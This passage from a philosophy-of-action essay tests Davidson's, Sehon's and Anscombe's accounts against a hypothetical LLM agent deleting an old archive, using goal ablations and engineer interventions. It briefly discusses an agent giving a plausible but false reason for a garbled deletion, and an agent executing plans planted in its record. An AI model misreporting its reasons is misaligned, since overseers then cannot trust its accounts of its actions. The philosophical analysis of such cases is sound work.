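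Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask whether anything is *up to* the system. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. On their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved, the ways it can respond, and its surroundings, and they change all three in turn. They conclude that current language models aren't agents, but suggest that an agent might be built by giving a language model a lasting memory and tools. The deleting agent has tools, and it would come closer to their model if it also kept and used a record of its past work.

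Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that memory and tools are enough. A language model keeps no record of its own from one exchange to the next, may answer the same question differently each time, may change its answer if the wording changes slightly, and deals with the world only through text. So it is hard to say whether two runs belong to the same agent, or where the agent ends and its instructions begin. They add that we can't reliably identify agentic behaviour in a model's activations, only in what the model and the software around it produce. That seems partly right, since the researchers could call a pattern "the privacy goal" only after seeing how it affected what the agent did. But once they have labelled the pattern, they can test it by removing it, and watching the output can't replace that test.

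Others find it easier to credit these systems with goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on many theories of what those are. On Jerry Fodor's theory, for example, someone who wants something has a sentence in a mental language that plays the right role, and some language agents keep text files of sentences about what they have observed and what they want. The paper allows that a theory modelled closely on human psychology might exclude them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, and finds good reasons to credit many AI systems with desires in this sense. To the objection that a model which answers different users inconsistently has no settled beliefs or desires, it replies by drawing on Daniel Dennett's view that the usefulness of treating something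 as an agent is evidence that it is one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes AI systems that exercise "some degree of agency".

However, usefulness may not single out one set of goals. When someone reaches her office without her keycard and turns back, we assume she wants to get in, and can then work out what she believes about the card. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations predict the same behaviour. The paper suggests that studying systems that act as well as talk may help, since their actions can contradict what they say. This is one reason the system considered here is an agent that deletes files.

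Some of these writers ask how a system came to have its states, and others ask how the states now work. The second question is enough for the comparison below. Suppose both agents were trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, keep a record of what they have done, and behave much the same when someone rewords their instructions. A reader who thinks even such an agent has no goals can take "the privacy goal" to mean a state that steers the agent as a goal would steer a person. On that reading, the verdicts below show only which deletions resemble actions done for a reason.

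### What Davidson could learn from the numbers

On Davidson's view, the goals must favour the deletion and cause it. In the essay that follows *Freedom to Act* in his collection, he says that someone who acts with an intention need not have reasoned at all, but must have attitudes from which he *could* have reasoned that the action was desirable. Both agents meet this condition because each has the goal of freeing space and has information that deleting a large file frees some.

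Removing the goals shows that they caused most of the deletions. The orderly agent deleted the archive in 92 runs out of 100 with the privacy goal and in 6 without it. So at most 6 of the 92 deletions would have happened anyway, and at least 86, or 93%, depended on the goal. By the same calculation, at least 32 of the garbling agent's 34 deletions, or 94%, depended on its space goal.

Researchers can also find out which goal made the difference in one particular deletion. If they recorded the random numbers the program used, and the hardware does the arithmetic the same way each time, they can repeat the run exactly and then repeat it with one goal removed. If the archive survives without the privacy goal but is still deleted without the space goal, the privacy goal made the difference on that occasion.

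This method fails if one goal takes over when the other is missing. Suppose a third agent deletes the archive in 93% of runs, in 89% without the privacy goal, in 91% without the space goal, and in 4% without either. Removing either goal alone suggests that it didn't matter. The researchers then remove the privacy goal again, but hold the signal that the command-writing part receives from the space goal at the level recorded in the original run. The agent now deletes the archive in 5% of runs. When they instead remove the space goal and hold the privacy signal fixed, it still does so in 92%. So in the original run the privacy goal caused the deletion, and the space goal was a backup that would have caused it if the privacy goal had been missing.

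Löhrer and Sehon objected that the causalist can't observe the chain of events in Larry's brain. She can observe the chain in this agent, and doing so settles a case that removing one goal at a time can't settle. This is the best evidence inspection gives for Davidson's side, since it supports the claim that *something* causal distinguishes the reason an agent acted on from a reason it merely had.

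It doesn't support the claim that causing is enough. By the measure above, the space goal causes the garbling agent's deletions as firmly as the privacy goal causes the orderly agent's. Only the rows below the first three distinguish the two agents. A meaningless pattern of the same strength garbles the commands almost as often, so it doesn't matter that the goal's pattern represents free space. McDonnell would conclude that the cause, properly described, was a strong disturbance whose content doesn't match the deletion. But a system could be so fragile that only the space goal garbled its commands. The meaningless pattern would then have no effect, and we would need the last two rows, which test whether the deletion changes with what the goal requires and stops if the agent is instructed not to delete. Those rows apply a form of the sensitivity condition, which comes from Bishop and Peacocke,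 not from Davidson's theory.

### A rule for one machine

Engineers who know how the agent works could write down a rule such as *this agent deletes a file for the sake of a goal if and only if the pattern for that goal reaches the command-writing part through the part that compares possible steps*. In the garbling agent, the pattern reaches the command-writing part directly. Suppose the rule agrees with the researchers' judgement in every run they check. It also satisfies Bishop's constraint, because it mentions only patterns and parts of a program. The engineers have built something like the species Mele had to imagine, whose wiring he could stipulate.

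This does not refute Davidson, who held that nobody could complete such an account. One of his reasons was that too much outside the mind affects it for there to be strict laws in mental terms. That reason is weaker for a program, since the text it has processed and the random numbers together determine every word that follows. But a faulty chip or a power cut can still change the output, and the description of the program does not cover those.

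Davidson's other reason was that we assign beliefs and desires by asking what makes most sense of the person as a whole. The engineers have to interpret the agent in the same way. Suppose that after an update the "privacy" pattern also becomes active when the agent handles trade secrets, and the agent starts deleting old contracts. We could say that it has acquired a new goal, or that it always had the broader goal of not keeping sensitive material, which had previously shown up only with customer records. The program runs the same way under either description. The engineers will choose the one that makes better sense of everything else the agent does, and what "goal" refers to in their rule depends on that choice.

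So the rule is compatible with what Davidson said, since he allowed rough generalizations. It covers one version of one program, needs revising when the program changes, and connects goals with machinery only roughly. But his pessimism matters less here than it does for people, because a rough rule is all anyone needs to decide why this agent deleted this archive.

The example also supports what the sunburn case suggested, that sorting actions from mere movements is a different task from predicting them. The engineers can compute every deletion in advance, garbled or orderly, but they can't tell which are which from the prediction alone. For that they need the separate rule, which they could write only after sorting some deletions.

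### Reruns as Sehon's test

Sehon asks what the agent would have done if its goal had required something else. We have to imagine the answer for people, but researchers can put software in that other situation and observe what it does. When the privacy rule required striking out names, the orderly agent did so in 87% of runs and deleted the archive in 4%. The garbling agent kept deleting the archive even when doing so would no longer free any space. On Sehon's account, the orderly agent deleted the archive for the sake of privacy, while the garbling agent's deletion was not directed at any goal.

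Sehon's test has a practical advantage, because the researchers didn't need to find any patterns for it. They could run it on a system whose insides nobody can see, and Perrier and Bennett's doubts about identifying agency in activations wouldn't affect it. It also copes with imperfect behaviour. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Sehon as holding that whatever systematically fails to behave in a way that makes sense is, to that extent, not an agent. Suppose someone replaced "do not keep" with "get rid of" in the orderly agent's instructions, and the rate of deletion fell from 92% to 41%. The new wording gives the agent no reason to behave differently, so on Sehon's view we would have less ground for attributing any goal to it.

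His requirement that the goal be of value to the agent is harder to apply. We can't assume that a program values privacy the way we assume that Josephine wanted to play outside. Researchers could look at what the agent gives up for privacy elsewhere, such as whether it will spend an extra hour striking out names when deleting would be quicker. But that only adds more behaviour for the counterfactuals to explain. Someone who thinks that valuing requires feeling, or caring about how things go, will not accept such behaviour as evidence of value.

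Sehon holds that the internal route doesn't matter to the explanation, because the goal explains the deletion whatever machinery carried it out. The agent with a goal in reserve makes this hard to maintain. If its records had been recent, it would have deleted the archive for space, and if the disk had been half empty, it would have deleted it for privacy. Sehon can look for other differences between the goals. Privacy would also require deleting a copy of the archive on a machine with plenty of room, and freeing space on this disk would not, so if the agent went on to delete the copy, it was pursuing privacy. But suppose there was no copy, and the two goals would lead to the same behavior in every other test the researchers could run. Sehon would have to say either that the agent was pursuing one of the goals, without being able to say which, or that there is no fact about which it was pursuing.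 A researcher who held the signals fixed would have an answer to that question.

He could reply that she has only found out which state moved the agent, and that she calls this its reason because she is already a causalist. The reply is consistent, but I doubt that many people faced with a deleted archive would accept it. Either state would have led to the deletion, but only one did, through the part of the program that normally turns goals into commands. That seems a good enough basis for calling that state the agent's reason.

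Software raises a further difficulty for Sehon, who already accepts a causal reduction for the heat-seeking missile. If the engineers' rule is correct, the disk agent seems to allow a causal reduction too, and causalism would be right about it. To resist this, Sehon would need some feature that the agent shares with people but not with missiles. Our ignorance of how people work can't be that feature, because an explanation may be reducible even if nobody has reduced it yet.

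### When an outsider steers the agent

Norm's Martians took over his body and made it carry out what he intended. An engineer could do the same to the orderly agent by reading each command it chooses, blocking it and sending an identical one herself. She would hand back control if the agent were about to change course. Reruns would give the same figures as before. Sehon, who holds that Norm climbs the ladder, should also say that the agent deletes the archive.

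This is easier to accept for the agent than for Norm. Programs often pass commands to one another, and a program that forwarded them automatically would not change who deleted the file. Unlike such a program, the engineer chooses to send each command. But the agent's boundaries are less clear than those of a human body, and we may have no firm view about whether she is inside or outside them.

In another experiment, she adds the privacy pattern to an agent that lacks it. The agent deleted the archive in 5% of runs before the change and deletes it in 86% after. If the records are only three years old, it deletes the archive in 8% of runs. The agent therefore behaves as though it had always had the goal. For example, it checks dates and strikes out names when the rule requires it. Sehon's test implies that it deletes the archive for the sake of privacy.

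A review of Sehon in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses a case of Mele's that raises the same issue for people. A dean wants more work out of Beth, a philosopher who is far less industrious than her colleague Ann. He has neurologists implant Ann's values in Beth so firmly that she can't get rid of them. The next day Beth works for fourteen hours, reflects on her new enthusiasm and wholeheartedly approves of it. Mele and the reviewer think that she isn't responsible for her day's work, though it is aimed at something she values and the right counterfactuals are true of it. The reviewer adds that reasons seem to be someone's own only if she acquired them in a suitable way, whereas Sehon holds that the causal history of behaviour has no bearing on whether it is a free action.

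Beth's case is a problem for Sehon because he treats free, responsible and goal-directed actions as the same thing. If we separate them, we can say that Beth worked in order to do philosophy but wasn't free. We have to separate them for software, since every goal the agent has comes from its training, its instructions or someone's tampering. A goal the company gave the agent can still be the agent's reason for deleting an archive.

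The engineer can also leave the agent's goals alone and watch the disk herself. Whenever she sees records older than seven years, she pushes the command-writing part into deleting them. Deletion occurs in 95% of runs when the records are old and in 5% when they are recent. If the company's rule changes, she pushes the agent into striking out names instead. Someone who runs Sehon's test without knowing about her will conclude that the agent is pursuing privacy.

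If the researchers run the test again while she is away, the agent leaves old records alone. Sehon can say, surely correctly, that the goal was hers, since attributing it to the agent doesn't make sense of what the agent does in her absence. But to say this he has to decide which parts of the arrangement belong to the agent and hold those fixed while varying the rest. For the same reason, Shkolnikov separated a model from the software that keeps prompting it. So although the causal route isn't part of Sehon's explanation, he has to know something about it to tell whose behaviour he is explaining.

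Sehon can also appeal to Norm's amazement. We don't know how to check whether an agent is amazed, but researchers can see whether it tries to undo what has happened. It might restore the archive from a copy in 70% of runs after the engineer's push, but in only 2% after she adds the privacy goal. Restoring the archive makes no sense if the agent wanted it gone. This evidence fits Sehon's method well because it concerns what the agent does next, and he doesn't need to suppose that the agent feels anything.

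### Asking the agent why

An agent built on a language model can answer when someone asks why it deleted the archive, so Anscombe's "Why?" seems easier to apply here than Sehon's test is to a pigeon. But it is hard to know whether to trust the answer. Asked afterwards, the garbling agent might reply that it was opening the archive and that the log shows a deletion, which would be a proper way to reject the question. Or it might reply that it wanted to free space, which would be a sensible reason but a false one.

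Shkolnikov's models would justify a choice picked at random, but when he had fixed both the choice and the reason in advance, they gave the reason he had fixed. A model's explanation is therefore good evidence when the reason was already in the text it had processed. Otherwise, the model may be working out a reason from the record of what it did. An agent that explains itself by reading its own log is like the detective who follows Anscombe's shopper.

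What the agent writes before it acts is a better candidate for practical knowledge. Suppose the orderly agent writes "Deleting the archive, because its records are over seven years old" and then issues the command. Researchers can replace "Deleting the archive" with "Striking out the names", and the agent then strikes out the names in 84% of runs, so the sentence leads to what it describes. They can also introduce a hidden fault that makes the command remove a different file. In 79% of runs the agent puts that file back and deletes the archive, and in 4% it changes its account to say that it meant to remove the other file. It usually treats the mismatch as a mistake in what it did, as the shopper does when he comes home with margarine.

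The garbling agent writes "Opening the archive to check the dates" and then deletes the archive. It can learn about the deletion only from the log, and when it does, it usually tries to undo the deletion. Anscombe's test therefore rules out the garbled deletion as an intentional action without any calculation of rates.

The test also deals well with side effects that the agent didn't know about. Suppose the archive contained the only copy of a contract. If asked why it destroyed the contract, the orderly agent could truthfully answer that it didn't know the contract was there. Davidson would also say that the agent didn't destroy the contract intentionally, because a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In the essay on intending, he imagines a man who wants to get to England and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. The man's reasons explain why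 he boarded a plane marked "London", but he didn't intentionally board a plane for Ontario. Someone investigating a harmful deletion should therefore ask about it under the description that makes it harmful.

One objection to the claim that the agent has practical knowledge is that it reads its own plan as it would read anyone's. If researchers plant a plan in its record, it will probably carry that out too. This objection is less damaging than it seems, because a planted plan can still guide the agent. Anscombe says that a shopper's list is related to his purchases in the same way whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. But the shopper knows whose list it is, and an agent that can't tell a planted plan from its own lacks something that people ordinarily have.

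A follower of Anscombe may also hold that practical knowledge requires awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have immediately available to their awareness both that they are doing something and what they are doing it for, which distinguishes their actions from the merely purposive movements of a spider. None of the tests above could show that the agent has such awareness. If such awareness is necessary, "Why?" applies here only in a derivative sense, and the orderly deletion is merely purposive, like the spider's movements. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately leave consciousness out of their conditions for agency, so a follower who includes it will also disagree with them about which systems could qualify.

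### Where the verdicts differ

| Case | Davidson | Sehon | Followers of Anscombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly deletion | For privacy, which caused it | For privacy, which the deletion tracks | For privacy, if the written plan counts as knowledge |
| Garbled deletion | Caused by the space goal, but not in the right way | Directed at no goal | The agent learns of it from the log |
| One goal in reserve | The goal whose signal led to the command | Undecided if the goals agree in everything else | The goal in the plan |
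| Engineer resends the agent's commands | Unclear whether this is the right way | The agent acts | Unclear whose knowledge leads to the deletion |
| Engineer adds the privacy goal | For privacy | For privacy | For privacy, if the plan changes to match |
| Engineer pushes the command | For the engineer's reason | For the engineer's goal, once the test leaves her out | The agent learns of it from the log |

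The readings disagree more when the agent's plan names the wrong goal. Suppose the orderly agent, with the same figures as in the first table, writes "Deleting the archive to free space". Davidson would say it acted for privacy, because the privacy goal caused the deletion. Sehon would agree, because the agent keeps to what privacy requires and ignores whether any space becomes free. Kietzmann answers Davidson's challenge by saying that the reason someone acted on is the one that figures in her practical knowledge, which seems to imply that the agent acted to free space.

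A follower of Anscombe can avoid it by applying the test of mistakes to each part of the sentence. If the command removes the wrong file, the agent corrects what it did, so "deleting the archive" passes. If the deletion frees no space, the agent does nothing, so "to free space" doesn't describe anything it was trying to bring about. When researchers change those words to "to please the manager", the agent still deletes the archive in 91% of runs. We reach this correct answer by observing what the agent does in other circumstances, as Sehon recommends, and by altering a possible cause to see whether the deletion depends on it, as a causalist would.
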